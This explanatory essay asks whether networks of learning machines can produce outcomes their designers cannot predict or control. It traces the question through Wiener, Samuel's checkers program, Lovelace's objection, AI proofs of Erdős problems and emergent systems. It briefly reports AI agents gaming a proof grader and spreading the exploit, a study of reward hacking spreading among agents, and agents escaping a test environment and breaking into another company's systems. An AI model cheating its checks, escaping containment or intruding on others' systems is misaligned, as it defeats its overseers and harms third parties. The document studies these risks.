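# Can networks of intelligent robots produce outcomes their designers cannot predict or control?

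## The question and the terms it needs

Some philosophers of technology and AI safety researchers argue that networks of intelligent robots can produce outcomes their designers cannot predict or control. AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The argument goes back to Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician who warned that machines able to learn would do things their makers had not foreseen, too fast for anyone to step in. Later writers extended the warning from single machines to machines that react to one another.

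In a recent case, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set 100 AI agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, others copied the trick from a shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" every remaining problem, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026). The researchers had put the whole system together themselves, including the choice of model, the ban on cheating, the grader and the library, yet they got a result that nobody had intended. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen it, or perhaps nobody had looked for such problems in advance.

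### Robots, agents and designers

A *robot* is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts on the world through motors. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage reprinted from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described the parts: a fast computer as the central nervous system, photoelectric cells or thermometers as sense organs, motors for movement, and gauges that tell the computer what the motors have actually done.

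An *agent* is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. A software agent with a faulty program to repair will open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the failures and try again, with little human direction along the way. A robot is an agent with a body. The DeepMind provers had no bodies, but they belong to the subject all the same, because the argument turns on machines that choose, learn and influence one another, and nothing in it requires wheels or arms. (A body does change things. A robot can injure someone directly, but it can also move no faster than its motors allow.)

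A *network of intelligent robots* is a group of two or more learning or reasoning machines, with or without bodies, that exchange messages, share what they learn or react to one another. Two driverless cars reacting to each other at a junction form a network even if they exchange no messages. A *swarm* is a large group of agents that coordinates mainly through local interaction or shared messages, with no fixed central commander.

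*Designer* means the people who build, train, connect and deploy the machines, taken together. They may not know one another. One company trains a model, another turns it into an agent, and a customer connects fifty copies and puts them to work. Any one of these people could easily be surprised, and that would prove little. The argument is interesting only if all of them, pooling what they know, would still have failed to predict or stop the outcome.

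### Feedback, and why it worried Wiener

Wiener took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be. Wiener and Bigelow worked on a device to predict its path. The Open University explains that the corrections came from outside the device, which kept revising its prediction and aim as the aircraft moved.

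This is an instance of *feedback*, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the next action. Wiener (1948) gave a more familiar example in *Cybernetics*. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system continuously receives information about how far the hand is from grasping it, and each stage of the movement reduces that distance. Most of this happens without the person's attention. If this information is lost and nothing replaces it, the person can no longer pick up the pencil, a condition called ataxia.

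Wiener called the study of such processes *cybernetics*, the science of control and communication in machines and living things. The name comes from the Greek word for helmsman, a derivation that *What is an internet?* (Nemenyi, 2019) also draws on. The name fits because a helmsman checks the heading, moves the rudder, and checks again.

Control requires both the power to act and information that arrives early enough to act on. An off switch provides only the power. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. If a machine processes data faster than a person can follow, the supervisor may learn too late that it was time to switch it off.

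Wiener had also seen that his mathematics could be put to military use. Steve Heims writes in his introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that after the war Wiener openly refused any further military work, and that most of his scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric at best.

### What makes a machine a learning machine

A *learning machine* changes its own rule for choosing actions in the light of past results. A thermostat uses feedback but doesn't learn, because the rule by which it switches the heating on or off in response to the temperature never changes. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), defined learning in terms of messages. A system turns an incoming message into an outgoing one according to some principle, and there is a standard for judging how well it does. The system learns if it adjusts the principle so that its performance by that standard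 tends to improve.

Wiener's standard example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Roughly, a simple program of this kind scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces won or lost, freedom to move and command of the board, each with a certain weight. It then plays the move with the highest score. If it did only this, an opponent who found a trick that beat it once could use the same trick every time. The learning version periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted its wins better than its losses and draws, and adopts those weights. The programmer chooses the factors, but the program sets their weights from its games. Wiener reported in 1960 that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them.

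Today's agents complicate the definition slightly. Most run on language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of human text. Training changes the model's rule, but developers usually fix the result before they release it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran every agent on a fixed, released model, and the agents still behaved very differently after reading a record of what their teammates had tried and which attempts had passed. Whether that counts as learning is debatable, but past results changed what the machines did next, which is what matters for the argument.

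### A short history of the claim

The fear is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were a kind of mechanical life that was evolving and might one day supplant people. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose inhabitants had destroyed most of their machines for this reason. Butler drew an analogy with Darwin but said little about how machines would come to supplant people. About a century later, Wiener commented that the machines of Butler's time had involved only power, whereas those of 1960 had begun to involve some thinking and communication as well.

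Wiener's concerns in *Cybernetics* in 1948 were largely political. He expected the new science to add to the concentration of power, and saw only "a very slight hope" that better understanding of man and society would outweigh this. He brought his ideas to general readers in 1950 with *The Human Use of Human Beings*. By his 1960 article, his main concern was the machine itself. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be both effective and dangerous as a result. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he judged that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". In *God and Golem, Inc.*, published in the year he died, he used the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* to ask whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, one that he might lose, and he put the inventor of a game-playing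 machine in the creator's place.

Wiener's examples are mostly single machines. Those in his 1960 article include a checkers program, a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a war, and an automatic bottle factory that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. When Wiener discusses two agencies working together, he mainly means a person and a machine. He did expect messages between machines to play a growing part in society, and Nemenyi derives a whole concept of the internet from his writings, but that concept is a later scholar's construction. Extending the argument from one learning machine to a network of them requires a separate argument, which should not be attributed to Wiener.

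Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, went further in *March of the Machines* (1997), arguing that machines would become more intelligent than people, who might then be unable to stop them. In *Never mind killer robots*, Yasseri (2017) emphasised the number of machines rather than their intelligence. He drew on his research into the bots that edit Wikipedia to argue that even simple programs, each behaving well, can produce results nobody expects when they interact. In 2026 the problem became real for software. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* discussed the DeepMind study alongside an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, communicated through message boards and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

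### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs:

1. Learning machines do new things, which nobody put into them.
2. Designers cannot foresee what those new things will be.
3. The machines act before people can correct them.
4. Connecting the machines adds outcomes that no single machine would produce.
5. People cannot bring machines that outperform them back under control.

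The conclusion is that networks of intelligent robots can produce outcomes that their designers can neither predict nor control.

The premises support different parts of the argument, so it does not fail if one of them is false. Premises 1 and 2 concern prediction, but there is a gap between them, because a machine may do something new that a competent designer would have expected. A child's first sentence, for example, is new but does not surprise the parents. Premise 3 concerns control and does not depend on novelty. Wiener stated that machines often beat people at a task through speed and precision rather than greater intelligence, so a designer who understands a machine perfectly may still be too slow to stop it. Someone who rejects premise 5 therefore still has to answer premise 3.

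Premise 4 makes this an argument about networks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* states that a group of agents may lack safe properties that all its members have, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise describe failures that do not reduce to those of individual agents. But some of the evidence better fits a weaker claim than "outcomes that no single machine would produce". In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated on a programming task when they worked alone, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. The presence of other agents made cheating much more common, but lone agents were already capable of it. The difference between a more common behavior and a new one may not matter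 much to people who have to live with the results, but it matters to a designer who wants to know whether testing machines one at a time could have given a warning.

Premise 5 is the most ambitious. Wiener supported a version of it with a comparison to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He also hedged, saying he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of thinking for a long time, even as that level rose.

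### Three senses of "cannot"

Much of the disagreement over these premises comes from the word "cannot", which may mean impossible in principle, impossible in practice, or merely not done.

A machine is unpredictable *in principle* if no designer could predict it, however patient, well funded or well informed. Only a proof or an argument from the nature of the system can establish this, because even after many designers have failed, a cleverer one might succeed.

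Something is impossible *in practice* when people lack the time, money or information to do it. The evidence comes from measuring how long people need to understand what a machine is doing, how long the machine takes to do it, and how well people did when they seriously tried to keep up. A claim of this kind can stop being true. Better instruments may make it easy to monitor something that nobody could monitor in 1960, though faster machines may undo that gain.

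In the third case, the designers could have foreseen or stopped the outcome with the means they had, but did not. Showing this requires a record of what they tested, what they monitored and whom they listened to.

Wiener's thesis is practical. He granted that people may sooner or later be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but he warned that they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished. Yasseri made a stronger claim when he called complex systems "intrinsically unpredictable". Yet part of his reasoning is that it is very difficult to know the exact state of such a system at any one time, which supports the practical claim better than the absolute one. His Wikipedia example, in which pairs of bots undid each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing, is even weaker evidence that prediction is impossible, because anyone could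 have studied the bots' software.

The DeepMind case is mixed. Some of the agents objected to the cheating and sent complaints to a channel they took to be a line to the organisers. The Next Web reported that nobody monitored this channel during the run and that the researchers read the complaints afterwards. Since nobody exercised control, we don't know whether an attentive person could have read the complaints, understood them and halted the run within 27 minutes. The same behaviour recurred in independent runs, so a designer who had seen it once would have had good reason to expect it again.

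## Whether a machine can do what its makers did not put into it

The first premise, that learning machines do things nobody put into them, contradicts an opinion older than the electronic computer. In the nineteenth century the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, another English mathematician, published her translation of an article about it by the military engineer L. F. Menabrea, along with her own *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces in full, she warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the machine's powers. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In a longer quotation from the University of Oslo Library, she adds that the Engine could follow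 analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", meaning that it could not reach a mathematical truth before mathematicians did.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, called the remark "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in a passage that Quotewise's *Ada Lovelace* reprints. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who believed machines could not surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, though, because careless programmers are also surprised by their own mistakes.

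In his 1960 article, Wiener attacked the popular version of the same opinion, the belief of "the man in the street" that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He rejected it entirely, partly because people concluded from it that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference. His main evidence that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations was that checkers programs showed originality, both in tactics that might be "quite unforeseen" and in how they weighted the parts of their strategy. He used the same kind of program to support a separate claim, that such programs escape from the completely effective control of their makers.

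### How Samuel's checkers program worked

Arthur Samuel finished the first learning version of his checkers program in 1955 and showed it on television the next year. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program worked in enough detail to check Wiener's claims.

A program cannot work out every possible game of checkers. Samuel estimated that there were about 10^40 choices to explore, and that a machine examining three of them every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. So his program had to judge unfinished games by adding up weighted features of each board. One feature was mobility, the number of squares to which a side could move. Another was the number of men on eight squares near the centre. The program scored each feature as the difference between the two sides, so a positive number meant it was ahead on that feature.

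Before moving, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own replies to those, usually looking at least three moves ahead. It looked further when a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20 moves. It scored only the boards at the ends of these lines of play and then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would choose the branch with the lowest score on his turns and choosing the branch with the highest score on its own. This procedure, called *minimax*, gave the program a move and a score for the current board based on the positions it could lead to.

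The program learned by comparing two scores. The immediate score, taken straight from the board, is only as good as the weights. The look-ahead score is more reliable, because some of what the weights were meant to predict, such as the loss of a piece, has already happened by the end of the line of moves. Samuel used the look-ahead score to correct the immediate one. If the immediate score was too low, he wanted more weight on the features that had counted in the program's favour and less on those that had counted against it. If it was too high, he wanted the reverse.

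As a simplified example, suppose the program measures its lead in pieces, mobility and the centre. The weight on pieces is fixed at 10. The weights on mobility and the centre start at 4 each, and the program can change them.

On the current board the two sides have equal pieces, and the program leads by 3 in mobility and trails by 2 in the centre. The immediate score is 0 + 12 − 8 = 4. Looking ahead, the program finds that it can win a piece even against the best replies, ending with a lead of 1 in mobility and a deficit of 1 in the centre. That later board scores 10 + 4 − 4 = 10. Samuel called the difference between the two scores *delta*. Here it is +6, which means the immediate score was too low. The program therefore raises the weight on mobility from 4 to 5 and lowers the weight on the centre from 4 to 3. With these weights the current board scores 9 and the later board 12, which reduces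 delta from 6 to 3.

Later in the game the program has to choose between two boards, A and B.

| Board | Lead in pieces | Lead in mobility | Lead in the centre | Score with old weights (10, 4, 4) | Score with new weights (10, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | 0 | +3 | −2 | 4 | 9 |
| Looked-ahead board | +1 | +1 | −1 | 10 | 12 |
| Later choice A | 0 | +3 | −1 | 8 | 12 |
| Later choice B | 0 | +1 | +2 | 12 | 11 |

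The program would have chosen board B with the old weights, but it now chooses board A. The programmer never wrote an instruction to prefer A and may never have thought about either board.

The real program was more cautious. It calculated delta by comparing the score it had saved at its previous turn with the looked-ahead score at the current one. It then set the weights using a running record of how often each feature's contribution had the same sign as delta, rather than changing them by a fixed step. The feature with the strongest record got the largest weight, and the others got smaller weights in proportion to their records. Each new move altered a record by a sixteenth of the possible correction at first and by as little as a 256th later. If a record turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign, so that a supposed advantage counted as a drawback.

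Samuel did not let the program change the weight it gave to being ahead in pieces. He had noticed that a program adjusted only to make its immediate score match its looked-ahead score could succeed by measuring something useless. The number of squares on the board, for example, never changes, so two scores based on it would always match. The fixed reward for being ahead in pieces prevented this and also set the program's goal. If the sign of that reward were reversed, Samuel wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

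### What Samuel supplied and what he did not

Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the look-ahead, the fixed weight on pieces, the learning procedure and a list of 38 other features. The program used 16 of these features at a time and kept 22 in reserve. When one of the 16 repeatedly had the weakest record, the program moved it to the end of the reserve list and brought in the feature at the front. Samuel would have liked the program to invent features too, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so, so it could only choose from the ones he supplied.

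He could not have supplied the final weights, because he did not know them. He had tried and failed to define some of the concepts that expert players used. He had found some of the features on his list more or less by accident, and they had little to do with ordinary checkers lore. He also refused to give the program standard openings or other human advice on how to play.

Samuel trained the program by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Alpha got a black mark if it lost or was behind at the end, and after three marks its largest weight was cut to zero to move it off what was probably the wrong track. In a first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to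 the top with their signs reversed. Samuel regarded this as a fault. He found that bad play by the opponent often misled the program, and that new features rose to the top on too little evidence. He changed the procedure, and the second series was much steadier. After 42 games, the largest weight was 2^18, for a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. The feature in twelfth place had a weight of 2^4.

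So Samuel had to watch his program to learn how it behaved, and some of its behavior was plainly defective. This fits Wiener's claim that the weighting could be original, though an original weighting need not be good. Samuel had also built a version that learned by rote, storing more than 53,000 board positions with their scores. It soon imitated the masters' opening moves. The version that adjusted its weights never learned to play conventionally. It soon played a good middle game, but its openings tended to be weak. After 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Wiener also noted that checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame.

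Samuel's abstract gives 8 or 10 hours of machine time for the program to surpass the person who had written it, somewhat less than Wiener's 10 to 20. This difference matters less than how well Samuel himself played, and he did not present himself as a strong player. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program during its first series called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of that series it was described as "a better-than-average player". Wiener sometimes claimed much more. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, defends Wiener against a charge of exaggerating about chess and quotes him as saying that checkers programs already played better than a master until the end game. But in 1967 Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that his much-improved program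 still could not outplay the masters. The evidence from checkers is enough to show that a program can surpass the person who wrote it, though not that this program had surpassed everyone.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson, and he published a reply in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, answering Wiener's use of the genie of the *Arabian Nights* to illustrate his warning. Samuel argued that a machine does not work by magic and has no will, and that except for rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, what look like the machine's intentions are either intentions that the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine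 derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Wiener could have accepted the second alternative more easily than Samuel supposed, since his cybernetics applied one theory of feedback to both people and machines. But he could answer Samuel without taking a position on the human will, because the first premise does not require the machine to have a will. Samuel's program had no will and still arrived at weights that Samuel did not know.

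Two decades later Samuel had not changed his mind about whether machines have a will. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's 1952 paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* "level-headed" on the whole. Wiener had argued in it that the dangers of machines did not come from "an independent will", and that machines only gave material form to human stupidities and shortcomings. Samuel observed that computers had become far more complex since then, "but the conclusion is still valid". He accused the later Wiener, however, of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and gave the 1960 article as an example.

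Samuel's comments show only that he still denied machines a will of their own, because they do not repeat the sentence that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. He was not sceptical about what computers could do. He pointed out that they had succeeded best at storing and processing information, which Wiener in 1952 had thought they could not do.

### Two meanings of "put in"

Wiener and Samuel hardly disagreed about the facts, and neither believed that the machine had acted outside its program. Samuel wrote in his abstract that the program learned to play better than its author, starting from features whose correct signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". Wiener accepted that the list of factors a program could consider might be rigid.

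Samuel counted everything that follows from a programmer's instructions as "put in" by the programmer, while Wiener counted only what the programmer knew or could foresee. In the example above, the preference for board A follows from the programmer's rule for changing weights, so in Samuel's sense the programmer put it there. But he would have to do the arithmetic to find this out, and in a real game he would have to redo it for every board the program examined, at every turn, with weights that kept changing.

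The inputs can therefore fix a consequence that nobody knows. The rules of checkers determine whether either player can force a win, but in 1959 nobody knew the answer, because examining every line of play would have taken 10^21 centuries by Samuel's estimate. Wiener drew the contrast with ticktacktoe, which has so few moves that a player can consider all the possibilities. For a machine that plays ticktacktoe, the two meanings of "put in" nearly coincide, because a patient designer can work out everything the machine will ever do. The two meanings differ more as the number of possibilities grows.

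Rules can produce a result their maker did not put into them, even without a computer. Papert tells how Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, proposed a set of rules for proving geometry theorems at a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. Before anyone had written a program, the participants tried the rules by hand on the school theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are also equal. The usual classroom proof involves drawing an extra line down the middle of the triangle. Minsky's rules led to a proof without that line. It takes a triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC, and compares it with the same triangle read in the order ACB. AB matches AC, the angle at A matches itself, and AC matches AB, so triangles ABC and ACB are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

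Everyone was surprised, including Minsky, although he had written the rules and people had carried out every step. No machine was involved, but the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby later credited the proof to a computer program and said it settled forever whether a machine can produce something new. The proof was not entirely new either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. A result can surprise its designers even if someone else already knew it, which makes it difficult to use surprise as evidence of originality.

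Samuel's sense of "put in" has its own difficulty, because his program also played against people, and their moves influenced what it did. Samuel could say that he put their contribution in, since he wrote the rule by which the program responded to its opponents. But then "put in" covers anything the machine might ever pick up from anyone, and it no longer helps a designer know what to expect. The difficulty is much greater for a language model, which has learned from more text than its developers could ever read.

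Once the two meanings are separated, neither man's conclusion follows. Wiener inferred from the program's victories that it had escaped its maker's completely effective control. But a program can beat someone who still controls it. Samuel could stop his program, and he described how an operator could return it to an earlier state by hand if the learning was going wrong. Wiener cared more about whether the operator would notice in time. Samuel's own words do not support the reassurance he offered. If a machine derives "subsidiary intentions" by following rules, and the programmer has not worked out where those rules lead, he may dislike the results as much as if the machine had thought of them itself. An article in an anthology from Creative Computing (1977) concluded more modestly that people are wrong to think that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer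 can accurately predict what it will do.

Wiener is therefore right about the first premise if "put in" means "knew about". Samuel is right if it means "supplied the causes of", but the premise depends on the first meaning, since a designer can supply the causes of a result without being able to plan for it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Samuel's checkers program does not settle the question, because a stronger player than Samuel might already have known the right weights. A better test would be whether a machine can answer a question that nobody has answered. Mathematics has many such questions, and a computer can check the answers.

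Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website, where 652 of 1,217 were unsolved in August 2026. Some have occupied whole fields for decades. Others were obscure, and AI systems have solved several of these by slightly modifying well-known methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, designed a test to avoid the easy ones. It asked Bloom to choose the unsolved problems he considered most important and difficult, and he chose 68 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

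A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program then checked every step and rejected any submission that changed the statement or assumed the result. This check removes the need to trust the model, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of AI proofs. People had already written 50 of the 68 statements for a public library. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

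Epoch AI allowed five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, but had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Four models solved nothing. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

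OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the budget meter used those of an older, cheaper model. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards and excluded a third solution from the official score because it had cost $405.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, the model solved five problems, for a total of more than $220,000:

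| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How tightly can one pack numbers whose subsets all have different sums? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
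| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can the number of links grow in a network that avoids a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first of these concerns sets of positive whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every way of choosing some of the numbers gives a different total. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, and their largest is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* such numbers. Doubling each time gives 2^(n−1), and the best earlier construction had lowered this to about 0.22 times 2^n. Erdős conjectured that this fraction of 2^n could not be made arbitrarily small. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any positive fraction,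 however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n. The proof does not establish how large those sets have to be.

The model could not have copied this answer, because as of August 2026 no solution to any of the 68 problems was known. In two of the five cases, the answer also went against what Erdős had expected. He and two colleagues suspected that the strange networks of problem 74 existed no matter how close to two-colourable their finite parts had to be. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if those parts are close enough to two-colourable.

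It is harder to establish how much of the thinking was new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts need time to distinguish new ideas from existing ones. After a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski judged that the four proofs of problem 126 contained three distinct arguments, all reasonably short and elementary. Bloom considered the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and could not yet say how it related to earlier work.

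Astra failed to solve 63 of the 68 problems, even though Epoch AI had it attempt 56 of those 63 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 attempts. The number solved by people and AI systems combined had since risen to 17 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were in a release of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month.

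Samuel could still say that nothing came out that had not been put in, since the proofs resulted from OpenAI's training of the model and the problems, papers and tools that Epoch AI gave it. Lovelace's wording was narrower than Samuel's and fits Astra less well. She wrote that the Engine could do whatever people know how to order it to perform, and that it had no power of anticipating mathematical truths. Epoch AI knew how to order a model to try problem 1, but neither it nor OpenAI knew how to solve the problem, or that Erdős's conjecture was false.

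## What designers can and cannot predict

Before Epoch AI ran its test, nobody could have said which of the 68 problems Astra would solve, or how. The argument's second premise, a generalisation from cases like this, is that designers cannot foresee the new things their machines will do. Whether this is true depends on how specific the prediction must be. *Prediction in detail* means saying which particular actions a system will take. *Prediction of bounds* means saying what range of outcomes it will stay within. An insurance company cannot name the customers whose houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate how many there will be and set aside enough money to pay their claims.

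### AlphaGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Google DeepMind puts the number of possible board configurations at 10^170. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one, according to Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*.

AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings adjusted in training. The policy network selected moves and the value network predicted the winner. DeepMind first trained the program on thousands of expert games and then had it play thousands more against different versions of itself. Samuel had also used self-play, but his program's weights were labelled, unlike AlphaGo's settings, so he could see that one of them stood for control of the centre.

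*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". Nobody could have named Lee Sedol's moves in advance either, so *Robot behaviour is creeping beyond our control* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) is misleading when it contrasts such machines with people, whose responses one can often predict. Anyone who could predict a champion's every move could play just as well by making those moves. Designers who build a program that plays better than they do should therefore expect to be unable to predict its exact moves, unless they can run a copy of it.

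DeepMind could still predict a good deal about AlphaGo. The program would never put a stone on an occupied point, because DeepMind had built its search to consider only legal moves, and no opponent could change that. It would probably win its match against Lee Sedol, because it had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, and had gone on training since. This second prediction was less certain because it was an estimate from past games, and Lee did win the fourth game.

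### Rules without a shortcut

A designer may know every rule a system follows and still be unable to work out the result without running it. In 1986 the computer scientist Chris Langton invented an imaginary ant that walks on an endless grid of black and white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square.

On an all-white grid, the ant first draws small, often symmetrical patterns. After a few hundred steps the pattern becomes irregular and stays that way until about step 10,000. The ant then repeats a 104-step cycle forever, moving a short distance diagonally each time and leaving a regular strip behind it. Neither the strip nor the number 104 appears in the rules, and people learned of the cycle only by running the ant.

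In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called results like this *weakly emergent*. A feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but the only way to derive it is to simulate the system step by step. The emergence is weak because these things fully determine the result. Anyone who worked through the rules by hand would get the same strip every time, so Samuel could have accepted weak emergence and still claimed that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

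Designers may learn very little about a system's outcome from its starting conditions. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. One starting pattern of seven live squares, called "diehard", vanishes after 130 rounds. Another seven-square pattern, the "acorn", keeps changing for 5,206 rounds and leaves 633 live squares.

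Yet a system with no shortcut to one answer may have a shortcut to another. Mathematicians have proved that Langton's ant can never stay inside a limited area, whatever the starting pattern, and the proof does not require running it:

1. The ant turns at every step, so it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves. As a result, it enters any given square always horizontally or always vertically.
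2. Suppose it stayed in a limited area. There would be some squares it kept returning to forever, and eventually it would visit no others.
3. Take the top row of these squares, and the rightmost square in that row. If the ant enters this square horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn, because it no longer visits the squares above and to the right.
4. But each visit changes the square's colour. On its next visit the ant turns left instead and goes up, out of the area. If it enters the square vertically, a similar argument sends it out to the right.

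This is a prediction about the ant's whole future. By contrast, nobody has proved that the repeating cycle always appears, although it has appeared from every finite starting pattern people have tried.

The lack of a shortcut is also a limited obstacle, because designers can predict behavior by simulating it. A computer can run the ant's first 11,000 steps in well under a second. Designers can run a robot's program thousands of times in a simulated building before they let the robot into a real one.

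A simulation covers only the time and conditions that the tester chose, though. Someone who stopped the ant at step 9,000 would have reported that it wanders irregularly, with no reason to expect a change. Wiener saw the danger of choosing the wrong conditions when he discussed learning machines that might decide when to launch a nuclear war. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because enough real experience would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

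Other learning machines make the conditions harder to reproduce. To simulate one robot among many, a designer needs copies of the others as they will be when it is deployed, including whatever they will have learned from interacting with it. Testing the robot alone avoids this problem, but in Vaid's experiments, a designer who did only that would have badly underestimated how many agents cheat once they have seen a teammate get away with it.

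Standard tests do not yet give designers much help. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) criticises current evaluations of groups of agents built on large language models (LLMs) for relying on narrow benchmarks that cannot capture all the ways such groups may fail. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that many evaluations still measure task accuracy or tool use and neglect robustness and interaction between agents. It adds that agents may make up for one another's failures. A forecast based on single agents can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and designers need evidence about the group to know which.

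### Small errors that grow

Even a perfect simulation needs starting values, and in some systems a tiny error in them ruins the forecast. The standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of how a population changes from one year to the next. If *x* is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and *r* measures how fast it grows, then

next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*).

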